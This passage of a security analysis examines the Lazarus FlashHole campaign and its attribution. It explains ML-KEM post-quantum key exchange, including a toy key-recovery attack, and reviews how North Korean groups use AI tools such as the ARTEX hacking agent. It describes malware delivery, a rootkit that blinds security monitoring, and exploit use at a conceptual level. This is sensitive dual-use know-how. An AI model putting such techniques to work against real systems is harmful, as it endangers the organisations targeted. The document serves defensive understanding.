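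The tools, especially LPEClient, are the strongest evidence. Kaspersky had previously seen LPEClient in attacks on defence contractors and the cryptocurrency industry that it attributed to Lazarus. An impostor could copy the tool from an infected computer and reuse it to mislead investigators. Adding new profiling functions and a new key exchange would be much harder without the source code, which normally only the developers and their colleagues have. The updated LPEClient has both additions, which suggests that the attackers were connected to the people who wrote the earlier versions.

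Those colleagues may not all belong to one team. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the American network company Cisco, attributed a series of break-ins to Lazarus. The break-ins closely resembled attacks AhnLab had described, with the same entry method, similar web addresses and one shared hosting server, but the malware was different. Cisco Talos also saw similarities with techniques that Kaspersky had attributed to Andariel. Similarly, Andariel had exploited Innorix Agent before Lazarus did so in SyncHole.

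Kaspersky also had timing evidence in SyncHole. Most of the commands, malware creation times and first infections fell between midnight and 9 a.m. Greenwich Mean Time, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Pyongyang. Seoul is in the same time zone, so the infection times may only show when the victims were at work. The creation times are more useful, although a programmer can falsify them. Neither Antipov nor Gibson mentions a comparable analysis for FlashHole.

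Antipov and Fadda report that Kaspersky has roughly "moderately high confidence" that the attackers got in through CrossWeb EX, that they belong to Lazarus, and that the campaign is connected to SyncHole. The phrase does not give a probability, and security companies have no common scale for such wording. If the claim about CrossWeb EX were wrong, the attribution to Lazarus would not be much weaker, because LPEClient would point to Lazarus however it reached the computer.

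A bigger limitation is that the attribution, like nearly everything known about FlashHole, comes from one company's investigation. Neither Antipov nor Gibson cites a South Korean agency or a second security company that has examined FlashHole. The warnings from NIS and AhnLab make the account more plausible because North Korean hackers had exploited CrossWeb EX before, but they predate the campaign and cannot confirm it. SyncHole had somewhat more outside support, since Kaspersky reported the Innorix Agent flaw to KrCERT and learned that others had already reported attacks on it.

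The victim count is also less certain because it comes from one company, and malware that leaves little on the disk is hard to find afterwards. The GitHub repositories might have given a better idea of the scale, because each infected computer had its own identifier there, but Antipov does not say how many identifiers Kaspersky saw. Even a full list would count computers rather than companies, and would leave out computers that the attackers controlled only through Dropbox or hacked websites.

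## How ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key

ML-KEM gives two computers the shared key that symmetric encryption requires. Each computer sends the other one message, and someone on the route between them may be recording both messages. LPEClient used ML-KEM with the attackers' server, but it works the same way between a web browser and a bank.

An eavesdropper can also keep the recording and wait for better computers. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that America's adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt once quantum computers are available. A key exchange therefore has to withstand attacks for as long as the data needs to stay secret.

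### Why quantum computers threaten RSA more than AES

An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Multiplying two primes is quick, but ordinary computers have no fast way to recover them from a product of more than 600 digits, the usual size today.

In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor discovered how a quantum computer could factor large numbers. His algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, we can start with 7 and repeatedly multiply by 7, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 15. The results are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Halfway through the cycle the result is 4, and its neighbours, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the neighbours often share a factor with the number being factored, and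 a computer can find that shared factor quickly.

The length of the cycle is hard to find because the cycle is extremely long for a real RSA key. A quantum computer can work on a combination of many steps at once and make them interfere like waves. The wrong answers mostly cancel out, and what remains is enough to calculate the length.

In elliptic-curve key exchange, the other common method, the public key is a point on a curve, and the private key is the number of times a computer added a starting point to itself to get there. Shor's algorithm can find that number too. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024), which defines ML-KEM, gives the threat to both methods as the reason NIST began looking for replacements.

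Symmetric ciphers such as AES-256 have no known pattern of this kind. The best general quantum attack on them, which Lov Grover published in 1996, only speeds up guessing. It would search the 2²⁵⁶ possible AES-256 keys in roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. At a billion steps a second, that would take about 10²² years.

### Hiding a secret in slightly wrong equations

Key encapsulation has three steps:

1. **Key generation.** The receiver creates a public key and a private key, and sends the public one.
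2. **Encapsulation.** The sender uses the public key to create a shared secret key and a ciphertext, and sends the ciphertext.
3. **Decapsulation.** The receiver uses the private key to recover the same shared key from the ciphertext.

ML-KEM builds these steps on a problem called learning with errors, which the computer scientist Oded Regev introduced in 2005. A computer can easily solve a thousand ordinary linear equations with a thousand unknowns by combining them to eliminate one unknown after another. If each equation is slightly wrong, this method fails because combining the equations also multiplies and adds their errors until they obscure the answer.

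All the calculations are modulo q, which means that the computers keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number q. To generate a key, the receiver chooses a random table of numbers A, a secret s and an error e. The numbers in s and e are small. It then calculates

t = As + e

The public key is A and t, and the private key is s. For encapsulation, the sender chooses its own small random values r, e₁ and e₂, and calculates

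u = Aᵀr + e₁

v = tᵀr + e₂ + encoded message

Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. NIST's document uses y instead of r. The message is a string of random bits, with each 0 encoded as 0 and each 1 as about half of q. The ciphertext consists of u and v.

The receiver calculates v − sᵀu. Because t contains As, both v and sᵀu contain the same large term, sᵀAᵀr, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is

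encoded message + eᵀr + e₂ − sᵀe₁

The last three terms come from small numbers, so their total is small too. The receiver only has to check whether each result is closer to 0 or to half of q. An eavesdropper has A, t, u and v, but needs s or r to remove the large term.

The "lattice" in ML-KEM's full name is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. All the possible values of As lie on such a grid, and the error moves t slightly off it. Finding s means finding the grid point near t. This is easy in two dimensions but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible in as many as ML-KEM uses.

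### A toy example with one number

The following example uses single numbers instead of tables and is completely insecure. Let q = 97 and A = 37. The receiver chooses s = 2 and e = 1, so t = 37 × 2 + 1 = 75. It publishes 37 and 75.

The sender wants to send the bit 1, which it encodes as 49, about half of 97. It chooses r = 2, e₁ = −1 and e₂ = 1:

- u = 37 × 2 − 1 = 73
- v = 75 × 2 + 1 + 49 = 200, which leaves 6 modulo 97

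The receiver calculates v − su = 6 − 2 × 73 = −140, which is 54 modulo 97. That is much nearer 49 than 0, so the bit is 1. The errors moved the result by only 5. If the bit had been 0, the same random values would have given 5.

An eavesdropper who ignored the error and solved 37s = 75 modulo 97 would get s = 23 instead of the correct value, 2, so even an error of 1 makes ordinary algebra useless. But the eavesdropper could also try the few small values that s might have and see which one leaves a small error. ML-KEM prevents this by using many more numbers.

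### The size of ML-KEM-1024

ML-KEM-1024 uses q = 3329, and its A is a table with four rows and four columns, where 4 is the module rank. Each entry is a list of 256 numbers, where 256 is the degree, and the computers multiply these lists as polynomials. The secret therefore contains 4 × 256 = 1,024 numbers, each between −2 and 2. The number of possible secrets has 716 digits. Known attacks are much better than guessing, but far from practical.

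| | ML-KEM-512 | ML-KEM-768 | ML-KEM-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module rank | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Degree | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| q | 3329 | 3329 | 3329 |
| Public key | 800 bytes | 1,184 bytes | 1,568 bytes |
| Private key | 1,632 bytes | 2,400 bytes | 3,168 bytes |
| Ciphertext | 768 bytes | 1,088 bytes | 1,568 bytes |
| Shared key | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Intended to be at least as hard to break as | AES-128 | AES-192 | AES-256 |

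The public key holds t and a 32-byte random seed, from which both computers generate the same A. This makes the key much smaller than if it contained all of A, but it is still 49 times the size of a typical elliptic-curve public key.

The ciphertext is the same size as the public key. To keep it that small, the sender rounds u and v, which adds a little more error. The total error usually stays below about 120, while only an error of roughly 830 or more would turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. NIST puts the chance that the two computers accidentally end up with different keys at less than one in 10⁵².

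The polynomials also save a lot of work. The 16 lists in A contain 4,096 numbers but behave like an ordinary 1,024-by-1,024 table, which would contain about a million. Cryptographers call such a lattice structured because most of the large table repeats the same numbers in a fixed pattern. An attacker may be able to exploit that pattern, so some cryptographers prefer unstructured lattices despite their larger keys.

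NIST opened a public competition in 2016 and received 82 submissions. After three rounds of analysis, it chose Kyber, a method designed by eleven cryptographers, and published a slightly modified version as ML-KEM on 13 August 2024. NIST recommends ML-KEM-768 by default, and the larger version for those who need more security.

Most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, now support ML-KEM, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage also use it (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

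### Tampered messages and impostors

The equations above protect against someone who only listens, but not against someone who sends altered ciphertexts and watches how the receiver reacts.

The toy example shows why. Suppose a malicious sender encrypts a 0 with the same r, e₁ and e₂, so the receiver's result is 5. The sender then keeps resending the message, raising v by 1 each time. The receiver reads a 0 until its result reaches 25, which is closer to 49 than to 0, and then reads a 1. If the sender can tell when this happens, perhaps because the connection fails, it can subtract the 20 increases from 25 to learn that the result started at 5.

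The malicious sender chose r, e₁ and e₂, so they know that the total error is 2e + 1 + s. This gives the equation 2e + s = 4, which, combined with 37s + e = 75 from the public key, gives s = 2 and e = 1. The attack on the real equations takes more messages but follows the same principle, and it works if the receiver keeps using the same key pair.

The full standard blocks this with a technique that the cryptographers Eiichiro Fujisaki and Tatsuaki Okamoto developed. The sender still picks a random 32-byte message, then puts it and a fingerprint of the public key through a hash function, which scrambles data into a fixed-length string that nobody can feasibly reverse. Half of the output becomes the shared key, and the other half determines r, e₁ and e₂, which the sender no longer picks freely.

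Anyone with the message and the public key can therefore reproduce the whole ciphertext. After decrypting the message, the receiver does this and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. If v is off by even 1, the two don't match. The receiver then produces an unrelated key from the received ciphertext and a secret random value, without reporting an error. The two computers now have different keys and cannot communicate. Because this happens after any alteration, the malicious sender learns nothing about s.

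A programmer can still undo this protection by accident, for example by writing software that takes slightly longer when the ciphertexts differ. NIST requires programs to keep the result of the comparison secret and destroy it afterwards. An evaluation for Japan's government cryptography programme (Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues, 2026, in *CRYPTREC*) examines such leaks separately from the mathematics.

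ML-KEM also does not verify who is at the other end. Anyone can generate a key pair, and nothing in a public key identifies its owner. Someone who controls the connection could replace the receiver's public key with their own, agree on one secret key with the sender and another with the receiver, and read everything while passing it along. The check for altered ciphertexts would not help, because both exchanges would be valid.

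Software therefore needs another way to check the public key. Websites use certificates with a digital signature from an organisation that the browser trusts. NIST (2024) released standards for post-quantum signatures, including ML-DSA, alongside ML-KEM. A simpler option for developers who control both computers is to build a trusted public key into the program before they distribute it.

### Anthropic's lattice results of November 2026

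Nobody has proved that ML-KEM's equations are hard to solve. Cryptographers trust them because many people have tried and failed to find a fast method, so a new method can weaken that trust even if it is too slow to use.

On 30 November 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on work by unreleased versions of its model Claude. The papers come with computer-checked proofs of 132 main statements, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026). One paper presents a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems, of the kind ML-KEM is based on, in quasi-polynomial time.

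The term "quasi-polynomial" describes how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling the degree n from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² steps. With a simple quasi-polynomial formula, n raised to the power log₂ n, the same doubling raises it only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. These numbers only illustrate the growth, and Anthropic's attack takes vastly more work.

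The outside assessment came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 academic and industry cryptographers. Several of its members had received the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking ML-KEM-512, the smallest version, would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Guessing the 256-bit shared key would take fewer.

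All three versions of ML-KEM keep the degree n at 256, and the stronger versions use a higher rank. This also works against the new attack, because its advantage appears as n grows and the computation it needs increases very quickly with rank. ML-KEM-1024 has the highest rank of the three.

The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson was more worried at first. Shortly before the paper came out, he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that these structured problems could no longer be expected to be hard for quantum computers, though he saw no imminent danger to current encryption. He pointed out that researchers often make impractical algorithms faster. He had never understood why NIST didn't accept larger keys and use a less structured lattice. After reading the paper, he added an update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), saying that the effect on encryption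 might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computation that a higher rank requires.

Anthropic has also become less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices, although it tried and failed to turn its method into a practical attack. Its other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. It found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers.

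CIRG mentions other recent attacks on structured lattices that do run on ordinary computers. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is. CIRG describes the improvement as slight and does not estimate how much computing power these attacks would need against ML-KEM.

On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to adopt them faster. CIRG also wants adoption to continue, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026) brought forward its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027.

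ML-KEM-1024 remains secure against every publicly known attack, but its safety margin is less certain than it looked in October. CIRG expects the new attack to improve soon and doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break ML-KEM. It advises using the highest security level an application can support and combining methods based on different mathematics. In a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve exchange, for example, an eavesdropper would have to break both to get the key.

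AI companies have also found weaknesses that they have not published. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) report that US agencies said on 2 December that these discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but pose no immediate and widespread threat. The passages they quote do not name the systems, but older methods seem more likely than ML-KEM because the NSA responded by telling operators of sensitive government networks to switch to post-quantum encryption faster. OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar advice, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026).

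## What the post-quantum key exchange does for the attackers

In FlashHole, LPEClient used ML-KEM-1024 shortly before it fetched the next piece of malware. Gibson describes four steps:

1. LPEClient collects details about the computer and its security software.
2. It compresses and encrypts these details and sends them to the attackers.
3. It uses ML-KEM-1024 to set up an encrypted connection with the attackers' server.
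4. It downloads more malware over this connection and runs it directly in memory.

After the third step, both computers have the same secret key, and ML-KEM is no longer needed. A symmetric cipher, which Gibson does not name, then has to encrypt the malware.

LPEClient seems to send the details in the second step before the key exchange. If so, it encrypts them with some other key, perhaps one stored in the program, and ML-KEM does not protect them. It would make sense to protect the next program instead, because the attackers want to use it again elsewhere, while investigators who decrypted a list of installed security software would learn little that the victim doesn't already know.

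### Weeks after the final standard

Kaspersky's earliest evidence of post-quantum cryptography in Lazarus malware dates from September 2024, the month after NIST published the final ML-KEM standard.

The developers could have started work before the standard was final. Kyber's designers had released working code years earlier, because NIST required it from everyone who entered the competition. NIST chose Kyber in 2022 and published a draft standard in August 2023. A month later, the messaging service Signal began using Kyber-1024, the direct predecessor of ML-KEM-1024, in its app, whose source code is public.

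Kaspersky may well be right that Lazarus was faster than many legitimate security products, but the group was about a year behind Signal.

It is also unclear whether the September 2024 malware used the final standard. NIST changed a few details of Kyber, so a computer running the old version cannot agree on a key with one running the new version, and an analyst can tell the two apart in the code. In the statement that Gibson quotes, Sojun Ryu of Kaspersky refers only to "cryptography designed to withstand future quantum threats", which could describe either version. If the malware used the final version, someone in the group was following NIST's work closely. If it used the original Kyber, the developers may have copied older code, and the two dates would be close only by coincidence.

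### The Dream Job attacks of August 2026

Check Point Research, part of the Israeli security company Check Point, had already described a similar key exchange ten weeks before the FlashHole report. Its analysis, published on 11 August 2026, covered a new wave of Dream Job attacks on defence and aerospace companies. Mascellino reports activity or targeting in France, Germany, Brazil and India. Some of the targets worked on surveillance sensors, drones and robotics.

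*North Korean Lazarus Group Uses Windows Zero-Day in Operation Dream Job* (Paganini, 2026) describes two infection chains. In one, victims downloaded an encrypted archive containing a genuine PDF viewer and a malicious DLL. The DLL displayed a job description from the American arms maker Lockheed Martin while loading MISTPEN, a small program that downloads other malware. In the other, victims installed a doctored PDF viewer that checked every document they opened for a hidden marker. When the viewer found one, it launched a backdoor called Troy from inside the document.

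The post-quantum exchange belongs to the MISTPEN chain. After MISTPEN had surveyed the computer and made sure it would survive a restart, it loaded a module whose only task was to fetch an exploit. Mascellino describes what the module did:

1. It collected identifying details about the computer.
2. It asked the command server for four public keys.
3. It used them to generate new secret keys with Kyber or ML-KEM, and sent the encapsulated result back.
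4. It requested the exploit, decrypted it and ran it in memory.

The exploit used CVE-2026-68820, a flaw in the part of Windows that handles network connections. If two operations happened at just the right moments, Windows kept using memory it had already released, and an attacker could put their own data there. Attackers who already had access to a computer could use the flaw to gain SYSTEM privileges, which allow more than an ordinary administrator can do, but they could not use it to get in from outside.

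They needed those privileges for FudModule, a rootkit (malware that tampers with the operating system to hide an attack). It removed the components that security products use to monitor files and disabled 94 sources of Windows event records. The latest version, 3.1, could also interfere with Smart App Control, a Windows feature that blocks untrusted programs.

Accounts differ slightly on what the key exchange protected. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* says it protected the exploit, while Hive Pro's *Operation Dream Job* reports that the module used the new key to decrypt and run the FudModule rootkit. Both are probably right, since Mascellino also writes that FudModule arrived through the exchange. The exploit and the rootkit may have come in one package.

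### Four keys and two more ciphers

Mascellino does not explain why the module requested four public keys. The developers may have wanted keys for separate purposes, such as one for each direction of traffic, or they may have combined four secrets into one. Four keys are not much safer than one, because breaking four ML-KEM keys would take only four times the work of breaking one, and the work for one is already impractically large.

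Whether the server created new key pairs for each victim would matter more. If it always used the same four, anyone who obtained the private keys, for example by seizing the server, could decrypt every delivery they had recorded. If it made new ones each time and then deleted them, old recordings would stay unreadable even to someone holding the server. This property, called forward secrecy, depends on how programmers handle the keys. ML-KEM does not provide it automatically.

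The traffic had two further layers of encryption. MISTPEN already encrypted its messages with AES, and the module added GOST-CBC. GOST is a Soviet symmetric cipher, and CBC chains blocks of data together so that repeated passages do not produce repeated output. GOST's design has been public since the 1990s, so its use is not evidence of Russian involvement.

Nobody can guess a properly generated AES key, so the second cipher adds no protection against an outsider who has only the traffic. It could help if an analyst extracted the AES key from MISTPEN, because the second layer of encryption would remain. Lazarus also seems to like unusual ciphers. Torisma, the Dream Job program that JPCERT/CC described in 2021, encrypted its traffic with VEST-32, which almost no other software uses.

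None of this kept the exploit secret for long. Check Point reported the flaw to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft confirmed it three days later and released a fix on 11 August. Check Point Research's *17th August* (2026), a weekly bulletin, counts 421 vulnerabilities in that month's Microsoft update. According to Mascellino, this flaw was the only one that Microsoft listed as already under attack.

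Microsoft's fix is good independent confirmation that the flaw was real, but the details of the key exchange come from Check Point alone. Tenable, Hive Pro and CERT-EU (the computer emergency team for the EU's institutions) summarised Check Point's report without adding their own analysis.

### Was FlashHole the first?

Fadda introduces FlashHole as the first Lazarus program to use ML-KEM-1024. This is wrong if it is read to mean that Lazarus had never used post-quantum cryptography before. Check Point's report came out earlier, and Fadda's own article includes Kaspersky's finding that the practice dates from at least September 2024.

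FlashHole may still be the first published Lazarus case in which researchers named the 1024 version of ML-KEM, because Mascellino does not state which strength the August malware used. The hackers could have used that version earlier, though.

In both cases, a program examined the computer, agreed on a key with the server, and only then received a valuable payload, which it ran in memory. The same developers may have written both programs, or one team may have borrowed the other's code. Comparing the two programs could settle this, but the coverage of the two campaigns includes no such comparison.

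### What any good key exchange provides

The exchange lets Lazarus encrypt downloads without storing a symmetric key in the malware, and much of its benefit to the group comes from this rather than from resistance to quantum computers. Storing a key is the simplest method, but an analyst who gets a copy of the malware can find the key and decrypt all the traffic that the victim's network has recorded. A company that keeps such recordings could then recover the later programs in an attack, even if they were never written to disk.

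With a fresh public-key exchange, a copy of the malware and a full recording of the traffic are not enough to decrypt it, because the secret key exists only on the two computers, usually for a short time. But RSA and elliptic-curve methods can provide the same protection, and nobody is known to have a quantum computer that could break them.

| Who wants to read the download | Key stored in the malware | New elliptic-curve exchange | New ML-KEM exchange |
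|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst with the malware and recorded traffic, today | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| The same analyst with a large quantum computer | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails, as far as anyone knows |
| Someone who captures the infected computer's memory at the right moment | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Someone who controls the connection and swaps the public keys | Succeeds with a copy of the malware | Succeeds unless the malware checks the keys | Succeeds unless the malware checks the keys |

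Quantum resistance changes only the second row. A trusted key built into the malware would prevent the swap in the last row, but the reports on the two campaigns do not mention one.

Lazarus has reason to add its own encryption because much of its traffic passes through other people's computers. MISTPEN communicated through files on Microsoft's OneDrive. Ordinary web encryption protects such files only on the way to Microsoft, which can read what it stores. In the August campaign, the attackers also sent commands through hacked webmail servers and websites, where a program called RelayShell passed messages along in simple text files. Check Point found evidence of at least 17 such relays.

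The owner of a hacked server may discover the files and hand them to investigators. If the files contain only public keys, ciphertexts and encrypted data, the investigators learn that someone was communicating but not what the programs contained. This is an advantage for the attackers, but an elliptic-curve exchange would also provide it today.

### Ransomware that advertised its encryption

Lazarus is not alone in using ML-KEM in malware. A criminal group named its ransomware Kyber, after the method's original name. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. infosecge's *Kyber Ransomware Sells Post-Quantum Crypto. Rapid7 Says It's a Lie* describes how heavily the group promoted its supposed use of Kyber1024.

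The American security company Rapid7 analysed two versions of the program that it had recovered from a single incident in March 2026. One used ML-KEM-1024, while the other advertised post-quantum encryption but did not use it. infosecge's headline is too sweeping, since the claim of post-quantum encryption was false for only one version.

Ransomware does not need a live key exchange. The criminals can put their public key in the program, which uses it to encrypt the keys to the victim's files. Only the matching private key, which never leaves the criminals, can decrypt those keys. RSA has worked well for this for years.

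Quantum resistance hardly affects the victim, who has to decide within days or weeks whether to pay. A company could store its locked files and hope that a quantum computer will open them one day, but few companies can wait years for their accounts or customer records. If the version without ML-KEM used conventional encryption properly, its victims were just as unable to unlock their files without the attackers' key.

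The claim was probably most useful for frightening people. A victim who believes the encryption is unusually strong may give up sooner on finding a way around it. A group that rents its ransomware to other criminals also has to attract customers, and "post-quantum" sounds impressive to them.

### Why Lazarus might have chosen ML-KEM

As a spying operation, Lazarus had no reason to advertise its use of ML-KEM, and the public learned of it only because researchers took the malware apart. Prestige could still matter inside North Korea, where, according to Sekoia, agencies compete for Kim Jong-un's favour. A developer could impress a superior by using the newest American standard, but there is no direct evidence for this motive.

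A more serious motive would be to stop someone who records the traffic now from decrypting it later. South Korean and American intelligence agencies might well keep recordings of North Korean operations. But by the time anyone has a suitable quantum computer, the contents will probably have lost most of their value to the attackers. The August exploit was useful only until Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the victims' investigators may have recovered the later programs by other means.

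Old recordings could still show which tools a team used against a particular victim, or connect two operations that nobody had linked. North Korea may also worry about its enemies' secret abilities, as other governments do. There is more reason to protect stolen documents, which can remain sensitive for decades, but in the reported uses, ML-KEM protected malware on its way to the victim. Gibson does not report that the FlashHole attackers used it to send documents out.

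Keeping malware from analysts is a much more immediate benefit. *Lazarus déploie deux nouveaux malwares et adopte la cryptographie post-quantique* (Loupia, 2026) treats the new encryption as a serious complication for anyone analysing what Lazarus delivers. That is fair if the alternative is a key stored in the malware, but any proper key exchange would provide the same benefit. ML-KEM adds only that some analysts and their tools may not recognise it yet, which slows them at first but will matter less as the method becomes common.

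The developers may also have had no strong reason for choosing a post-quantum key exchange. Someone who needed a key exchange in 2024 could find well-tested ML-KEM or Kyber code online for free and use it much like any other library.

Choosing ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version, required little thought either. It adds 864 bytes to the whole exchange compared with ML-KEM-768, which is much smaller than the malware that follows. The NSA also requires ML-KEM-1024 for US national security systems, so a programmer following the most cautious official advice would have made the same choice.

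It seems most likely that the developers took the key exchange from a public library, and that they had a general wish to protect valuable tools. This explanation requires no secret knowledge of quantum computers and fits a group that already used GOST and VEST-32. Researchers could test part of it by comparing the code in LPEClient with public libraries. A close match would show that the developers copied the method, but not why they chose it. Code written from scratch would suggest that they thought the method was worth weeks of work.

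If Lazarus wanted lasting secrecy, its design may be weaker than a web browser's. Browsers usually combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange, while Gibson mentions only ML-KEM in LPEClient. If LPEClient used no second method, the secrecy of the recorded downloads depends entirely on structured lattices, which looked safer in September 2024 than they do after Anthropic's results of November 2026.

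### Why the malware is still visible

Amir notes in a subheading that the encryption won't hide the malware itself. A processor cannot run encrypted instructions, so LPEClient has to decrypt the downloaded program and place it in memory in readable form, however strong the encryption was in transit. The secret key is also in memory, at least briefly.

Anyone who can examine the memory at the right time can therefore copy the program without breaking ML-KEM. Investigators can also run a captured copy of LPEClient on a test computer and let it carry out the key exchange. The server may send nothing if the computer's profile looks wrong, which gives the attackers another reason to collect the profile first.

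The attackers evidently know that encrypted delivery does not protect them on the victim's computer, because they also try to stop security monitoring there. LPEClient tries to disable a monitoring hook, and in the August campaign Lazarus used a zero-day to install a rootkit that blinded security software.

A firewall can still record when the computer contacted a server and how much data it received, because encryption does not hide the connection itself.

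### No reported link to AI

None of the reports on FlashHole or the August attacks connects AI with the adoption of ML-KEM. In the statement Gibson quotes, Ryu mentions AI and then post-quantum cryptography, but presents them as separate developments. Mascellino and Paganini do not mention AI in their accounts of the August attacks. Check Point Research's bulletin has a section on AI threats but lists the Dream Job attacks elsewhere.

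An AI model could still have helped, since by September 2024 chatbots could explain Kyber and adapt published code to a Windows program. But a competent programmer could do this without AI, and the Lazarus developers had been writing their own encrypted malware for years. The finished program would look much the same either way, so better evidence of AI use would have to come from the developers' computers or from an AI company's records of their accounts.

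## What other North Korean groups do with AI

The AI-made lures in FlashHole are a small part of North Korean hackers' wider adoption of AI. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published on 29 October, about a week after the campaign became public, examined how far different North Korean groups had adopted AI. Microsoft is in a good position to judge because many victims use its email and operating system, and it owns GitHub and LinkedIn, where North Korean hackers often look for targets.

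### Eight groups on a four-stage scale

IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), a detailed summary of Microsoft's findings, explains the ranking's four stages. Groups at the lowest stage, "emerging", are still experimenting with AI. The next two stages are "expanding" and "accelerating". Groups at the highest stage, "operationalized", use AI across their whole workflow.

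| Group | Stage | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Sleet | Operationalized | Fake recruiters for three invented companies |
| Coral Sleet | Operationalized | A system for hiding malware in private GitHub repositories |
| Jasper Sleet | Operationalized | CVs, interview answers and personas for fake IT workers |
| Diamond Sleet | Accelerating | Fake telecoms companies with tailored personas |
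| Onyx Sleet | Accelerating | More than 100 PDF lures, and an AI hacking agent |
| Pearl Sleet | Accelerating | The same AI hacking agent |
| Sapphire Sleet | Accelerating | Probable AI use in an attack on Rust software |
| Emerald Sleet | Expanding | Possible AI-generated voice and video |

Microsoft put no North Korean group at the "emerging" stage of AI adoption and judged adoption to be high overall. It also concluded that people still direct the operations.

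The scale measures how widely a group uses AI, not how dangerous it is. Jasper Sleet's fake IT workers spend their time writing job applications, answering interview questions and doing office work for their employers. A chatbot can help with nearly all of this, so they reach the top stage fairly easily. The Lazarus team that used a Windows zero-day against defence companies in August 2026 could rank much lower and still be harder to stop.

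MITRE treats Diamond Sleet as another name for Lazarus, so it is the most relevant group to FlashHole. Its fake companies and personas resemble the invented job seekers that Kaspersky found. Microsoft noticed that the group was targeting oil and gas companies again for the first time since 2023, but a change of target is not evidence of AI use.

### Three fake companies in a week

Between 8 and 12 June 2026, Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for a company that supposedly used AI to analyse blockchains, the public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. The group approached people working in cybersecurity, AI, blockchain and recruitment, then did the same with two more front companies. According to IntelFusions, each company had its own web addresses, social media profiles and knowledge of its industry, and all three appeared within a week.

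Microsoft infers from this speed and variety that Jade Sleet used generative AI to learn about its targets and contact more of them. That is plausible, because a language model can do in minutes much of the research and writing that the early Dream Job recruiters did by hand.

But outsiders can only see when the attackers start using a fake company, not when they start building it. Jade Sleet could have spent the spring preparing all three fake companies and then launched them together. It could also have assigned more people to the work. Both explanations are less likely than they would have been five years ago, since the group would have little reason to avoid using AI, which is cheap and useful. Still, the campaign's speed is only indirect evidence of AI use, and it can't show which parts of the work AI did.

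Microsoft found over 100 PDF lures that Onyx Sleet had created in August and September 2026 for large phishing campaigns against South Koreans. The files contained details tailored to their targets, and their metadata showed that the group had produced dozens at a time within a few minutes. Microsoft considers it highly likely that an AI platform made them.

Nobody can write dozens of documents by hand in a few minutes, so the timestamps are good evidence of automation. They are weaker evidence of AI, because office software has long been able to fill a template with names from a list. The wording of the documents would help tell the two apart, because a template repeats the same sentences with different names, while a language model can rewrite the whole text for each recipient.

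Making each copy of a malicious file slightly different helps attackers, whatever method they use, because security products often recognise such files by their hash. A hash is a fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the file changes, so blocking one PDF's hash doesn't block slightly different versions of it.

### ARTEX, an agent for breaking in

These examples all concern the preparation of an attack, but ARTEX can take part in the attack itself. It is a free, open-source tool for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. Such tools usually leave the decisions to the person running them. ARTEX is an AI agent, in which a language model chooses a step, runs the software for it, reads the result and decides what to try next.

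According to IntelFusions, Microsoft had seen Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet using ARTEX since late October. Microsoft published its findings on 29 October, so it can only have observed this use for days. It took the rapid adoption as a sign that North Korean groups will start using new AI tools as soon as they appear.

A month later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) listed six groups that had abused the tool, including the same two North Korean ones. They used it to explore networks, attack passwords and other credentials, and exploit web applications. Microsoft says the tool sped up the groups' existing work.

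The list also includes the Chinese state groups Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*, notes that the findings came out hours after newspapers reported that hackers had allegedly used ARTEX against the CIA and two other American intelligence bodies. Because ARTEX has so many users and, unlike LPEClient, is available to anyone, finding it on a network is very poor evidence of who is behind an attack.

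This is quite a change from March, when Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described hackers' use of agents as early experimentation. Microsoft had not seen hackers use agents at scale, and thought that unreliability and the risk to the attackers' own operations were holding them back. It is too early to tell whether those problems have gone away. An agent that scans thousands of websites can be wrong most of the time and still succeed, because it needs only one way in, but a single clumsy command inside a carefully chosen company can alert the defenders.

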